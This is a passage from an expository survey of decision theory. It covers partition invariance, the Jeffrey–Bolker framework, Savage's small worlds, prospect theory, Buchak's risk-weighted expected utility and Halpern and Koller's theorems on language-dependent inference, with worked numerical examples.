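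The theorem requires preferences to be complete, transitive and continuous, and to satisfy Averaging. It also requires the propositions to be *atomless*, meaning that every possibility can be divided further. The usual defence is that a coin toss can divide any possibility. "Rain" splits into "rain and the coin lands heads" and "rain and the coin lands tails", and another toss splits each of those. But a hiker who distinguishes four kinds of weather may have no opinions about the results of a thousand imaginary tosses. If she doesn't care about the coin, she can give "rain and heads" the same value as "rain", which makes the requirement less demanding. Atomlessness is still an idealisation, though Fishburn's survey of such theories lists a finite version by Zoltan Domotor from 1978.

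The remaining condition, Impartiality, is a test for equal probability. Suppose the hiker holds ticket 3 in a raffle and finds "ticket 1 wins" and "ticket 2 wins" equally disappointing. If she is indifferent between learning "1 or 3 wins" and learning "2 or 3 wins", she must think tickets 1 and 2 equally likely to win. Impartiality says that she should then remain indifferent if we replace her own win with some other result, better or worse than those two. In *The Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey admitted that "the axiom is there because we need it". In notes for a talk, Bolker (1998) compared it to the parallel postulate in geometry and called it a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles".

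### Two hikers with the same preferences

Even when someone meets all these conditions, her preferences usually don't determine her probabilities. Suppose Dana and Erik are thinking about tomorrow's weather, which will be sunny, cloudy or rainy. Both give desirability 0 to the proposition that it will be one of the three, which they already know.

| Proposition | Dana's P | Dana's Des | Erik's P | Erik's Des |
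|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 0.4 | 1 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Sunny or cloudy | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Cloudy | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Sunny or rainy | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Cloudy or rainy | 0.6 | −0.67 | 0.36 | −1.78 |
| Rainy | 0.4 | −1 | 0.16 | −4 |

Dana and Erik rank these propositions in the same order, and each of them satisfies Jeffrey's formula. Yet Dana thinks rain is more likely than cloud, and Erik thinks it is less likely. Erik minds rain far more than Dana does, which offsets his lower probability for it. For Dana, the gap in desirability between cloudy and rainy is as large as the gap between sunny and cloudy, while for Erik it is four times as large.

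Bolker's equations give the general recipe. Set the desirability of a certainty at 0, choose a number c greater than −1, and let

P'(X) = P(X) · (1 + c · Des(X))

Des'(X) = Des(X) · (1 + c) / (1 + c · Des(X)).

The new pair fits the same preferences as long as 1 + c · Des(X) is positive for every X. Setting c = 0.6 turns Dana's numbers into Erik's. If desirability had neither an upper nor a lower limit, only c = 0 would keep the expression positive, and the probabilities would be unique. But Joyce thinks there are compelling reasons never to have unbounded preferences, such as a version of the St Petersburg paradox.

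Dana and Erik have the same preferences, so none of this counts against representation invariance as a claim about preferences. It is a problem for anyone who hopes to infer a person's beliefs from her choices, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this problem may be one of the main reasons economists have largely ignored Jeffrey.

One might try to tell Dana and Erik apart by offering each a choice between £10 if it rains and £10 if it is cloudy. Dana should bet on rain and Erik on cloud, provided that £10 is worth as much to them on a rainy day as on a cloudy one. Savage's theory secures unique probabilities by assuming that such prizes exist for any two events. Joyce replies that this assumption is often wildly implausible. If one event is a peaceful old age and the other is a nuclear war, it is hard to think of any prizes that would make the two equally desirable.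 He therefore thinks that the uniqueness of Savage's probabilities is no reason to prefer Savage's theory.

Joyce also denies that preferences ought to determine beliefs. A Buddhist who has extinguished all desire can still consider some events unlikely. To get unique probabilities, he proposes adding conditions directly on the agent's confidence. For instance, Dana's judgement that rain is more likely than cloud excludes every c of 0.5 or more, and so excludes Erik's numbers. A complete ranking of propositions by confidence that obeys suitable axioms leaves only one probability function, and two further conditions link it to her preferences. The laws of probability then need their own defence. Joyce accepts this and gives up the hope of deriving them from rational preference alone, a hope he attributes to Ramsey and Savage, among others.

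Richard Bradley found another way to get unique numbers, by adding conditional propositions such as "if it rains, the café will close". Joyce objects that this approach needs its own assumption, that for any X and Y there is some Z such that the agent is indifferent between X and "Y and Z".

### The 2025 case for the Jeffrey–Bolker framework

Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025), in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, recommend Jeffrey's theory for agents who regard themselves as part of the physical world. They want a decision theory to have *richness*, which means including every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, even those about herself, and *austerity*, which means not making her evaluate things she is certain can't happen. They argue that Savage's theory fails both conditions, because it gives the agent no probabilities for her own acts and requires preferences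 over every possible assignment of consequences to states, including an act that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. In Jeffrey's theory, "I will pick up the pen" is a proposition like any other, and the agent can leave out absurd combinations. Herrmann and colleagues mention partition invariance only in a footnote, as an additional advantage.

A commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* said that Savage's framework can also be rich if one stretches the meanings of "state", "action" and "consequence". They suspected that Jeffrey and Bolker's conditions are stronger than Savage's, because the agent has to rank a more structured and theory-laden set of objects. That may be right about the objects, but Jeffrey and Bolker's agent also has fewer strange comparisons to make.

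Austerity causes more trouble when an agent thinks about what she won't do. Jeffrey's formula divides by the probability of A, so if a hiker is certain that she won't jump off the ridge, the desirability of jumping is undefined, and she can't use the theory to explain why she is right not to jump. When a commenter raised the general worry about counterfactuals, the reply was that much talk of what one should have done is about future choices. Someone who picks an empty room and says "I should have entered the other one" may be learning how to choose between the next two rooms. According to the same reply, this can't explain every use of counterfactuals. The hiker's refusal to jump looks like one of the exceptions.

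Another commenter pointed out that an event with probability zero can still happen. A physical constant must take some exact value, even if there are infinitely many possible values and each has probability zero. An atomless framework deals with this by including ranges of values, which have positive probability, and leaving out exact values.

The longest exchange was about the word "today". An agent wakes on seven successive days and each time chooses between two envelopes, one of which contains $100, and then forgets her choice. On the first day the money is placed at random, and on later days it goes into the envelope she did not choose the day before. If she believes each morning that envelope 1 has a 50% chance of holding the money, and always takes it, she expects $350 in total but can win at most $100. If she decides that envelope 2 is the better bet and always takes it, the money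 will be in envelope 1 from the second day on. The commenter concluded that "the money is in envelope 1 today" is not a proper event and has no probability. The reply was that "today" needs a precise meaning before anyone can assign a probability to that statement, and that there are several ways to define it. Until the word is defined, the proof of partition invariance can't be applied to a partition that uses it, because the proof needs a definite probability for each possibility.

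Another commenter asked why the framework needs Bolker's theorem, since one could adopt Jeffrey's formula as an axiom alongside the laws of probability. That is enough for partition invariance, because the proof uses only the formula and the multiplication of probabilities. It works even for a hiker with four kinds of weather and no coin. Atomlessness, Impartiality and the disagreement between Dana and Erik matter only if one wants to recover the probabilities and values from preferences.

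## Decision theories whose advice changes when outcomes are split

Jeffrey's theory guarantees partition invariance, but Savage's theory, prospect theory and Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory don't. In each of these three, replacing one outcome with the more detailed outcomes inside it can change the advice a person gets or their beliefs about the same events. Theorists have responded sometimes by changing the formula and sometimes by limiting which descriptions a person may use in it.

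### Savage's small worlds

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, admitted that it is an extreme idealisation to ask for consequences that settle everything the agent cares about. Taken literally, the demand means that a person makes only one decision in his life, how to live. Savage called the full model for that decision the *grand world*, and a simplified model for an everyday decision a *small world*. A small world is a coarsening of the grand world, because one makes it by neglecting distinctions between states rather than by leaving states out, as Savage explains in a passage quoted by Gyntelberg and Hansen (2004) in *Expected utility theory with "small worlds"*.

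In Savage's example, a man called Jones can buy a sedan or a convertible for a thousand dollars, or keep the money. The simplest analysis treats these as three enjoyments he is sure to get. But a convertible is fragile, and Jones will be glad he bought it only if he manages to take a long holiday somewhere warm. He would regret buying either car if someone in his family fell ill and he needed the cash, but he would be glad he had spent the money if inflation were high. So what the small world treats as a consequence is an act in the grand world, with different results in different states. Savage suspected that this is true of every consequence people actually consider.

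Savage called a small world a *microcosm* if calculations inside it agree with the grand world. The agent's preferences in the small world must satisfy his seven postulates, each consequence must have a utility equal to its expected utility in the grand world, and each event must have the same probability in both. A small world that satisfies the postulates but may fail the other two conditions is a *pseudo-microcosm*. Savage proved, somewhat to his surprise, that the utilities in a pseudo-microcosm always match the expected utilities in the grand world, though the probabilities may differ.

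### How orderly preferences can yield the wrong probabilities

Savage infers probabilities from bets like those offered to Dana and Erik. If Jones would rather win a prize in event A than in event B, Savage infers that Jones thinks A more probable. Suppose Jones's employer will send him either to the sunny south or to the rainy north, and he thinks these equally likely. A convertible would be worth 9 to him in the south and 3 in the north.

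| Ticket | Sent south (0.5) | Sent north (0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convertible if sent south | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Convertible if sent north | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Convertible either way | 9 | 3 | 6 |

In a small world where "convertible" is a single consequence, the first two tickets offer the same prize, so his preference for the first looks like greater confidence that he will go south. The southern ticket is worth 4.5 and a certain convertible is worth 6, which suggests a probability of 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. Savage's general formula is

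Q(B) = P(B) · E(h − g | B) / E(h − g),

where P is the agent's real probability, Q is the one inferred from his bets, h is the better prize, g is the worse one, and E is expected utility in the grand world. The inferred probability is too high when B happens to be an event in which h beats g by more than usual. For Jones it is 0.5 × 9 / 6.

Two destinations are too few for Savage's postulates, which require the agent to be able to divide the states into events as improbable as he likes. Savage therefore used a square with sides of length 1. Each point (x, y) is a grand-world state, and the probability of a region is its area. The small world ignores y, so each of its states is a vertical line. The prizes are nothing at all and a few multiples of a fixed positive function h(x, y), which gives the prize's utility at each point. Twice h is better than h, and h is better than nothing, on every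 line. Bets for any two of these prizes also rank the events in the same order, because the prizes differ only by a multiple of h. The postulates all hold, but the probability density that one infers from the bets is

q(x) = ∫ h(x, y) dy / ∫∫ h(x, y) dx dy.

Savage leaves h unspecified. If h(x, y) = x + y, the numerator is x + ½ and the denominator is 1. The right half of the square then gets probability 0.625, although its area is 0.5. The inferred probabilities are correct only if h has the same average on every vertical line.

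The error does no harm while Jones bets only for convertibles, since 0.75 × 6 is 4.5, the right value for the southern ticket. Suppose the prize is then cash, worth 5 to him in either place. If he uses 0.75, he values a ticket for cash in the south at 3.75 and gives up a sure gain of 3 for it, though it is worth only 2.5. He can avoid this by splitting "convertible" into "convertible in the south" and "convertible in the north". He can also include cash bets in the small world from the start. He would then be indifferent between winning cash in the south and in the north, but would prefer to win the convertible in the south. One of Savage's postulates rules out that pattern, so the enlarged small world would visibly violate it.

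### Can anyone tell when a small world is adequate?

A pseudo-microcosm is a genuine microcosm if learning which small-world event has occurred never changes how much better one prize is than another on average:

E(f − f′ | B) = E(f − f′)

for every pair of prizes f and f′ and every event B with positive probability. Savage complained that one can't check this "without taking the grand world much too seriously". Two prizes that keep the same values in every grand-world state, like the cash above, would be enough. But he conceded that the idea of such a prize also takes the grand world seriously, since one would have to know that nothing in it affects the prize's value.

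He thought people were unlikely to be misled in practice. When someone draws numbered tickets from a drum, for instance, the numbers don't affect how much the winner will enjoy a car. But he couldn't say in general what makes such cases safe, and he thought the lack of a usable test was a reason for caution.

Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, went further and argued that people construct their small worlds, along with the probabilities and preferences inside them. On this view, an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy, comparing a person's problem to a gambler's in a pure game of chance. The analogy is not always convincing, and sometimes another argument is better. The analogy is weak for Jones's convertible, because a gambler's winnings are worth the same to him whichever number comes up.

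Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, give conditions that are sufficient for a small world to be adequate. Their decision-maker considers some facts and some of her own choices, and overlooks others. Let a be the utility that comes from what she considers and b the utility that comes from what she overlooks. Her total utility must have the form

u = a + b + k·a·b

for some constant k, with 1 + k·a and 1 + k·b always positive. The facts she considers must also be probabilistically independent of those she overlooks. The best choice in her small world is then part of the best plan in the large one.

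To see why, rewrite the equation as 1 + k·u = (1 + k·a)(1 + k·b). Independence means that the expected value of this product is the product of the two expected values. She can therefore choose the best level for the first factor without knowing the second. If k is 0, the two utilities add up and she doesn't need independence. The utility function 1 − e^(−αc) for an amount of money c also fits, with k = −1. Someone with this function has the same attitude to a given gamble whether she is rich or poor.

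One of their sample decisions is whether to buy flood insurance for a house in Houston when a hurricane might strike Galveston. Suppose the storm that floods the owner's house would also close her workplace, but she has overlooked the risk to her job. Independence then fails, and if she has the exponential utility function, she undervalues the insurance in her small world. But to test whether hurricanes are independent of her job, she has to think about her job, which enlarges her small world. An adviser who has considered more than she has could use the conditions more easily.

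Gyntelberg and Hansen change the axioms. They require a sure prize to be equally good in every small world. They also require that, when two small worlds share an event, the two worlds contain equally good bets that give one prize if the event happens and another if it doesn't. The event then has the same probability in both worlds. But the proof needs prizes with a fixed value, and the value of Jones's convertible isn't fixed.

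Gaifman and Liu, in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, reduce the number of such prizes the theory needs. Savage's proof uses a *constant act* for every consequence, an act that brings about that consequence in every state. This can be absurd, since a traveller whose flight has been cancelled can't have the consequence "arrived by plane". Gaifman and Liu prove that two constant acts of different value are enough for evaluating acts with finitely many possible consequences. An agent still has to find those two, which is the step that troubled Savage.

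### Splitting a prize in prospect theory

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people choose between gambles, without recommending that they choose that way. In its basic form, the value of a gamble is

V = Σ w(pᵢ) · v(xᵢ),

where v gives the value of each gain or loss and w turns each probability into a decision weight. Small probabilities get more weight than their size warrants. The 1979 version had no equation for w, but in 1992 Tversky and Kahneman fitted one to people's choices. For gains it is

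w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61).

Suppose a ticket pays £100 with probability 0.2. Since w(0.2) is about 0.26, the ticket is worth 0.26 · v(100). Now suppose the organiser draws a card, and the ticket pays £100 if the card is blue or green, each with probability 0.1. Each chance has a weight of about 0.186, so together they weigh about 0.37. Listing the colours separately raises the ticket's value by more than 40 per cent, although the total chance of winning is still 0.2. This happens even if the agent doesn't care about the card's colour, whereas Jones did care where he would be driving his convertible.

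Kahneman and Tversky dealt with the problem by adding an editing stage, in which people simplify the gambles before they evaluate them. One step merges identical outcomes, so two 0.1 chances of the same outcome become one 0.2 chance. Another discards any option that is plainly worse than another available option.

Merging doesn't help if the green card pays £99. Let v(x) = x to keep the arithmetic simple. The coloured ticket is now worth 0.186 × 100 + 0.186 × 99, or about 37, while the plain ticket, which is better, is still worth 26. If both are on offer, the editing stage can discard the coloured one. But a sure £30 is worth 30, so the person's preferences would form a cycle, with the coloured ticket chosen over £30, £30 over the plain ticket, and the plain ticket over the coloured one.

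In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman tested the effect of merging outcomes. They asked people to choose between two lotteries in which the colour of a marble determined the prize.

| | White, 90% | Red, 6% | Green, 1% | Blue, 1% | Yellow, 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | $0 | +$45 | +$30 | −$15 | −$15 |
| Lottery B | $0 | +$45 | +$45 | −$10 | −$15 |

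B is at least as good as A for every colour, and all 88 people who saw this version chose B. A second group of 124 saw the same lotteries with the identical outcomes merged. A offered a 6% chance of winning $45, a 1% chance of winning $30 and a 3% chance of losing $15. B offered a 7% chance of winning $45, a 1% chance of losing $10 and a 2% chance of losing $15. In this group, 58% chose A.

The 1979 formula, extended to lotteries with this many prizes, fits the second result. With the 1992 weights, a separate 1% chance of a gain has a weight of about 0.055, while raising a chance from 6% to 7% adds only about 0.012. The formula therefore gives much more weight to A's $30 than to B's extra chance of $45. But the experiment is a problem for the editing stage, because merging identical outcomes was supposed to keep people's choices consistent, and here it hid from them which lottery was better.

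The economist John Quiggin proposed a better repair in 1982, and Tversky and Kahneman adopted the idea in their 1992 version of prospect theory. For gains, one ranks the outcomes from best to worst and gives each the weight

w(chance of doing at least this well) − w(chance of doing strictly better).

The blue card then weighs w(0.1), or 0.186, and the green card weighs w(0.2) − w(0.1), or 0.074. They add up to w(0.2), as they should, because the intermediate terms cancel however many colours there are. If the green card pays £99, the ticket is worth just under 26.1, the value of the plain ticket to one decimal place, and the preferences no longer form a circle.

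This *rank-dependent* formula never ranks a lottery above one that is plainly better, which is desirable in a theory that gives advice. But by itself it can't explain why 58 per cent chose A. A psychologist who adopts it needs another explanation, for example that these people didn't notice B was better.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak uses rank-dependent weights for a different purpose. She wants to know whether people who systematically depart from expected utility might still be taking rational means to their ends. *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014), a blog post, prepares for her formula by rewriting expected utility as a series of steps. One begins with the worst utility a gamble can yield. For each better level, one adds the size of the improvement multiplied by the probability of getting at least that much. Buchak applies a function r to these probabilities:

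REU = u₁ + Σ r(pⱼ) · (uⱼ − uⱼ₋₁),

where the sum starts at j = 2 and pⱼ is the probability of getting at least uⱼ. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, describes the result in terms of outcomes, each of which gets a weight that depends on its own probability and on the probability of something strictly better.

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is cautious, because a half chance of an improvement adds only a quarter of the improvement's value. For this r, the value of a gamble equals the average of the worse result from two independent plays. Splitting an outcome into equally good parts doesn't change a gamble's value, because the weights add up as they did for the coloured cards.

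A problem arises when the parts differ in value. Suppose that, depending on a fair coin toss, the agent gets either 100 for certain or a second toss that pays 100 or 0. She can value this gamble in two ways.

| Model | Outcomes listed | Value with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| Second toss valued first | 100 or "the toss", each with probability 0.5 | 25 + 0.25 × (100 − 25) = 43.75 |
| All final outcomes listed | 100 with probability 0.75, 0 with probability 0.25 | 0 + 0.5625 × 100 = 56.25 |

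In the first model, the toss by itself is worth 0.25 × 100 = 25, and she treats that value as an ordinary outcome. If someone offers her a sure 50 instead of the gamble, she takes it in the first model and refuses it in the second. An expected-utility maximiser values the gamble at 75 in both models.

No single value for the toss gives the right answer in both gambles. To get the correct 56.25 here, she would have to enter the toss at about 41.67. If the alternative to the toss were 0 instead of 100, the full list would be a 0.25 chance of 100, worth 6.25, and she would have to enter the toss at 25. The toss counts for more when the alternative is 100 because the chance of ending up with nothing is then much smaller. Jeffrey's averaging condition would give the toss the same value in both gambles.

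Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, accepts all this. She says an agent who calculates with the values of sub-gambles will get different "(and erroneous)" recommendations. The function r applies to the probabilities of outcomes that are valuable for their own sake, so the second model is right and the agent should refuse the sure 50. Her theory requires an agent to know more about her options than expected utility theory does, which Buchak counts as an advantage because the extra facts concern what ultimately matters in the decision.

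This reply works for the coin, where everyone can see the final outcomes. Thoma and Weisberg (2017) argue in *Risk writ large* that it causes difficulties for the Allais paradox, the best-known example used to support Buchak's theory. Of the lotteries below, most people prefer L₁ to L₂ and L₄ to L₃. No assignment of utilities lets expected utility theory fit both preferences. Buchak's theory fits both if, for example, r(p) = p² and the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2.

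| Gamble | Expected utility | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|
| L₁: 10% chance of $5 million | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| L₂: 11% chance of $1 million | 0.11 | 0.012 |
| L₃: 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million | 1.09 | 0.990 |
| L₄: $1 million for certain | 1.00 | 1.000 |

But money isn't valuable for its own sake. Someone who buys a house with $1 million may gain a lifelong friend next door, or find lead in the soil. If only final outcomes count, each sum of money is a gamble over how a life might go. L₄ is then no longer a sure thing, and the extra 1% chance of "nothing" in L₃ only slightly raises the existing chance of a bad life.

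Thoma and Weisberg replaced each amount with a bell curve of possible utilities, centred on 0, 1 or 2 and with a spread of σ. They then looked for functions of the form r(p) = p^x that would still produce the usual preferences. With σ = 0.1, any x from 2.05 to 2.9 works, but the range shrinks as σ grows, and at 0.2 or above no x works. Even 0.1 is implausibly small, because it implies a probability of 0.9999999999999 that a person's life would go better with the extra million. They also found that Buchak's model is risk-seeking instead of risk-averse on one natural way of writing out the gambles in full. They conclude that critics of expected utility use small-world examples to support a theory that only works in the grand world.

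Buchak's first answer is to question the numbers. She thinks $5 million probably has less than twice the utility of $1 million for most people, and that the curves shouldn't be symmetrical, because a million dollars mainly makes the worst lives much less likely. If she sets the ratio at 1.3 to 1 and gives the curves long tails on the appropriate sides, r(p) = p² produces the usual preferences with a spread of up to 0.17. The chance that a life with the million falls below 0.5 is then 0.003, which is small but not absurd. She admits that this is speculative, since nobody really knows how people with these preferences picture the money.

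Her other answer is that people take the thought experiment at face value, just as they don't propose jumping onto the tracks themselves in a trolley problem. They treat "$1 million" as standing for something good in itself, and say that L₄ risks nothing. She cites a small 2003 study by Oliver in which 14 of 38 people showed the same pattern of choices about health, which is more plausibly valuable for its own sake. If people really ought to see the money as a gamble, she says, they are misapplying reasoning that is still sound when an outcome is truly certain.

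This last point keeps the idea that caution can be rational, but it makes the theory harder to use. Outside thought experiments, almost every outcome a person can name is a gamble over other outcomes. If the hiker follows Buchak's theory, she can't assign a rough value to "wet, but the café was open" and use it in every plan, even if she has estimated its value on its own perfectly.

A similar difficulty concerns where one decision ends and the next begins. Suppose an agent with r(p) = p² can toss a coin up to a hundred times, winning 100 or 0 each time. If she considers each toss alone, it is worth 25 to her, so she would refuse to pay 30 for it. If she considers the hundred tosses as a single gamble on the total, they are worth about 4,720, or 47 each, because very bad totals are unlikely. She should then be willing to pay 30 each for the whole series. In *Risk aversion and the long run*,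 Thoma (2019) argues that, under common assumptions about framing and choice over time, rational agents are guided by their attitudes to long courses of action such as this series. Buchak's theory then gives almost the same advice as expected utility theory. Thoma argues that if we relax these assumptions, we can no longer say that the theory captures a steady disposition towards risk.

### Refuting, repairing or restricting a theory

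Theorists are least tolerant of a violation when the added detail doesn't matter to the agent. No one defended the extra value that the 1979 formula gives to a prize split by the colour of a card. The extra value came from adding weights that should not simply be added, and Quiggin's repair removed it while keeping the idea that people overweight small chances. If such a formula couldn't be repaired, that would be a good reason to reject it as a guide to choice. It could still be used to describe behaviour, because people's choices do sometimes change when identical outcomes are merged.

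When the detail does matter, as with the convertible, theorists more often restrict where the theory applies. Savage's formula is correct if the consequences include the weather where Jones will be driving, and the error comes from using a small world that leaves it out. This restriction is useful only if a person can tell whether her small world includes the details that matter, which she can do for a lottery drum but often can't for a car or a house.

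Buchak's theory is a disputed case because she and her critics disagree about what a decision theory has to do. Joyce holds that any reasonable theory must work at the level of detail people actually have, and by that standard the coin example refutes Buchak's theory. Buchak holds that the theory need only be right about fully specified outcomes. An ideal agent who could list all of them would have a single ranking of her options, which no relabelling or harmless refinement would change. Replacing the toss with 25 would misdescribe this agent's options, because it omits the spread of results, which she cares about. But if a person can't list all the outcomes, whether she takes the sure 50 may depend on how finely she has divided them.

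## Equal treatment of unknown possibilities and the limits of invariance

An agent who follows Buchak's theory starts with probabilities, but someone with almost no evidence has to come up with them first. If she treats all the possibilities alike, which seems fair, her probabilities may depend on her vocabulary, because the number of possibilities depends on how she divides them up. Her choices may then depend on her vocabulary too. Halpern and Koller proved that any general method of forming opinions that avoids this problem entirely must give up much of its power to reach conclusions that don't follow logically from the evidence.

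### One object in two languages

The *principle of indifference*, which Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed in 1774, gives equal probabilities to possibilities when one has no reason to think any of them likelier than another. *Maximum entropy*, a method that the physicist Edwin Jaynes championed, extends the idea to people who know a little. The entropy of a probability distribution P over a finite set of states is

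H(P) = −Σ P(s) · log₂ P(s),

which measures how evenly P spreads probability over the states. For two states, it is 1 if each has probability 0.5, and about 0.47 if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The method selects the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what the person knows. If she knows nothing, that is the even distribution. If she knows only that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, an example from Jaeger (2013), in *Measure Selection*, the method selects 0.6, the permitted value closest to even.

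Halpern and Koller imagine someone who has no information about whether an object is colourful. If "colourful" is the only relevant word in her language, there are two states, and maximum entropy gives each a probability of 1/2. Now suppose she has the words "red", "blue" and "green", and by "colourful" she means "red, blue or green". Each of the three words may be true or false of the object. That makes eight combinations, and the object is colourful in seven of them. (Some of the eight are objects with several colours. If an object could have only one, there would be four states and the answer would be 3/4.)

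Suppose she can choose between 70 units of utility for certain and a bet that yields 100 if the object is colourful and nothing otherwise.

| | Only "colourful" | "Red", "blue" and "green" |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful states | 1 of 2 | 7 of 8 |
| Value of the bet | 50 | 87.5 |
| Her choice | the sure 70 | the bet |

She has learned nothing about the object, and the prizes are worth the same to her in both languages. The averaging condition can't prevent the reversal, because it takes probabilities as given, and here the method has changed them.

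The other example starts from the information that half of all birds fly. A language with the words "bird" and "flies" has four states. The even distribution over them fits the information, so an unknown creature is a bird with probability 1/2. A language with "bird" and "flying bird" has only three possible states, because a flying bird must be a bird. The creature is a flying bird, a bird that doesn't fly, or not a bird. Creatures that aren't birds now share one state whether or not they fly, so the even distribution makes the unknown creature a bird with probability 2/3.

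One rival to maximum entropy has the same trouble. It averages all the permitted distributions with equal weight, which puts the coin's chance of heads at 0.75. Jaeger points out that the answer changes if the vocabulary also contains a word for whether the coin is a quarter, even though nothing connects that with heads. It falls to about 0.73, because there are now four states, and the lower permitted chances of heads can be spread over them in more ways.

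### What Halpern and Koller proved

Halpern and Koller define an *inference procedure* broadly enough to cover all such methods. An agent's information is consistent with a set of probability distributions. The procedure selects some or all of them, and at least one if the set is not empty. The agent then accepts whatever holds in every distribution selected. Maximum entropy usually selects a single distribution. Logical entailment selects the whole set, so the agent accepts only what its information guarantees. This is safe but allows few conclusions. For example, an agent that knows only that at least 90% of birds fly can conclude nothing interesting about red birds, although it has no reason to think that colour matters.

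One invariance requirement is *robustness*. Suppose an agent that has the word "colourful" learns that an object is colourful if and only if it is red, blue or green. This connects an old word with new ones without ruling out any probability that "colourful" might have had. Under a robust procedure, adding such information never changes a conclusion stated in the old words.

The theorem is that every robust procedure is "essentially entailment". If such a procedure yields the conclusion that a probability lies strictly between two numbers, the information it was given already guaranteed that the probability lies between them or equals one of them. The proof assumes that the procedure can handle any statement that bounds an event's probability, that it can still handle its old information in an enlarged model, and that it can handle two pieces of information together if it can handle each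 alone. It also assumes that there are models of every finite size and that any two models can be combined into a larger one. None of these assumptions looks like a good one to reject.

*Representation independence* is a weaker demand. It uses the faithful maps introduced earlier, which preserve the logical relations among events. If one translates the information by any such map, the procedure must yield exactly the old conclusions, translated by the same map. The second theorem concerns what Halpern and Koller call objective information, which specifies that some event is certain and gives no probabilities between 0 and 1. From such information, a representation-independent procedure can conclude that an event has probability 1 if the information implies it, and 0 if the information rules it out. For any other event, it can conclude at most that the probability lies strictly between 0 and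 1.

A simple example shows roughly how the proof works. Suppose that a procedure, given no information, assigns "colourful" a probability α strictly between 0 and 1. Take a second model with four states, red, blue, green and colourless. A faithful map can send "colourful" to "red" and "not colourful" to the other three states, so "red" must have probability α. The same reasoning applies to "blue" and "green". But another faithful map sends "colourful" to "red, blue or green", so that must also have probability α. Because the three colours are mutually exclusive, their probabilities add up to 3α. So α = 3α, which is impossible because α is greater than 0.

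Halpern and Koller consider these maps so natural that no good definition of invariance should exclude them. But a map from "colourful" to "red" compares two different questions about which the procedure has equally little information, so it isn't a redescription. A person who knows what the words mean can give "colourful" a probability of 3/4 and "red" 1/4 without valuing any one bet in two ways. The theorem therefore limits methods that use only the logical form of the information and ignore what the words mean.

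When the information includes probabilities, a representation-independent procedure can go beyond entailment, though perhaps not in a useful way. Halpern and Koller describe one that, given only the information that an event has a probability of at least 1/4, concludes that the probability is at least 1/3. Given any other information, it concludes only what that information entails. In a 1995 version of their paper, they claimed that representation independence, together with a mild condition about irrelevant information, limits procedures to entailment in every case. Jaeger found a counterexample of this sort.

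By the third theorem, no representation-independent procedure that can handle bounds on probabilities always makes the convenient assumption of independence by default. Suppose an agent has some information about the rain and none about whether the café is open. Under this assumption, the two are independent, so the probability of "rain and open" is the probability of rain multiplied by the probability of "open".

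Renaming four states shows the difficulty. Suppose that it rains with probability 0.6 and that a café is open with probability 0.7, independently of the rain. Now replace "open" with "match", which is true if it rains and the café is open, or if it is dry and the café is closed. "Rain" and "match" describe the same four states as "rain" and "open", but they are not independent, because a match has probability 0.7 if it rains and only 0.3 if it is dry. An agent that started with "rain" and "match" and assumed that they were independent would therefore have different opinions about the café. An agent that makes no independence assumptions can't set irrelevant information aside, so learning that a bird is red may leave it with no opinion about whether the bird flies.

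### Settling for some invariance

Halpern and Koller think their results support the view that a choice of language carries information, or at least a bias about what the world is like. But they don't think every difference in language should matter. If one agent has sensors for temperature and motion, another has sensors for colour and distance, and neither has observed anything yet, it would be strange for them to disagree about how far away a tree is. It would be even stranger if swapping sensors made them swap opinions.

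They also find that some faithful maps are too odd for us to require that preferences survive them. For example, a map might replace "someone has a key" with "someone has a key, and so do the people called c₁ to c₁₀₀". Formally this adds nothing, because all hundred names might belong to one person. But anyone who assumes that different names usually belong to different people will become much more confident that a given villager has a key.

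So they propose invariance under a chosen class of maps. The agent starts with a set of *priors* for each model, which are the probability distributions it considers before receiving information. When information arrives, it moves each prior P to the nearest distribution P' that fits, where the distance is

KL(P' ‖ P) = Σ P'(s) · log(P'(s) / P(s)).

If the agent learns that an event is certain, this update amounts to ordinary conditioning, in which the probabilities of the remaining states keep their proportions. Halpern and Koller prove that the resulting procedure is invariant under a faithful map exactly when the priors in the two models correspond, meaning that each prior in either model has a partner in the other that gives the translated events the same probabilities.

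Maximum entropy is the special case with one even prior for each model. It is invariant whenever a map splits every state into the same number of finer states. For example, dividing "colourful" and "colourless" into three shades each leaves both at 1/2. The preference over the sure 70 reversed because the new words divided only the colourful objects. An agent that wants invariance under every faithful map has to start with all the priors that rule nothing out, which reduces its reasoning to entailment.

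An agent that wants to keep default independence can start with all the priors under which separate subjects, such as weather and cafés, are independent. Its conclusions then stay the same under any faithful change of vocabulary within each subject and any reordering of the subjects. They may change if the new vocabulary includes "match", which mixes the two subjects. This is a sensible compromise, but someone has to decide how to divide the subjects, because the mathematics takes that division as given.

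Jaeger avoids choosing a class of maps by applying maximum entropy to the coarsest division of the states that can express all the information. Suppose we know only that the probability of life on Mars is at most 0.9. If the language has the single word "life", ordinary maximum entropy gives life a probability of 0.5. If it has "plant life" and "animal life" instead, the probability is 0.75, because three of the four combinations include life. Jaeger's method gives 0.5 in both languages, because the information distinguishes only life from no life.

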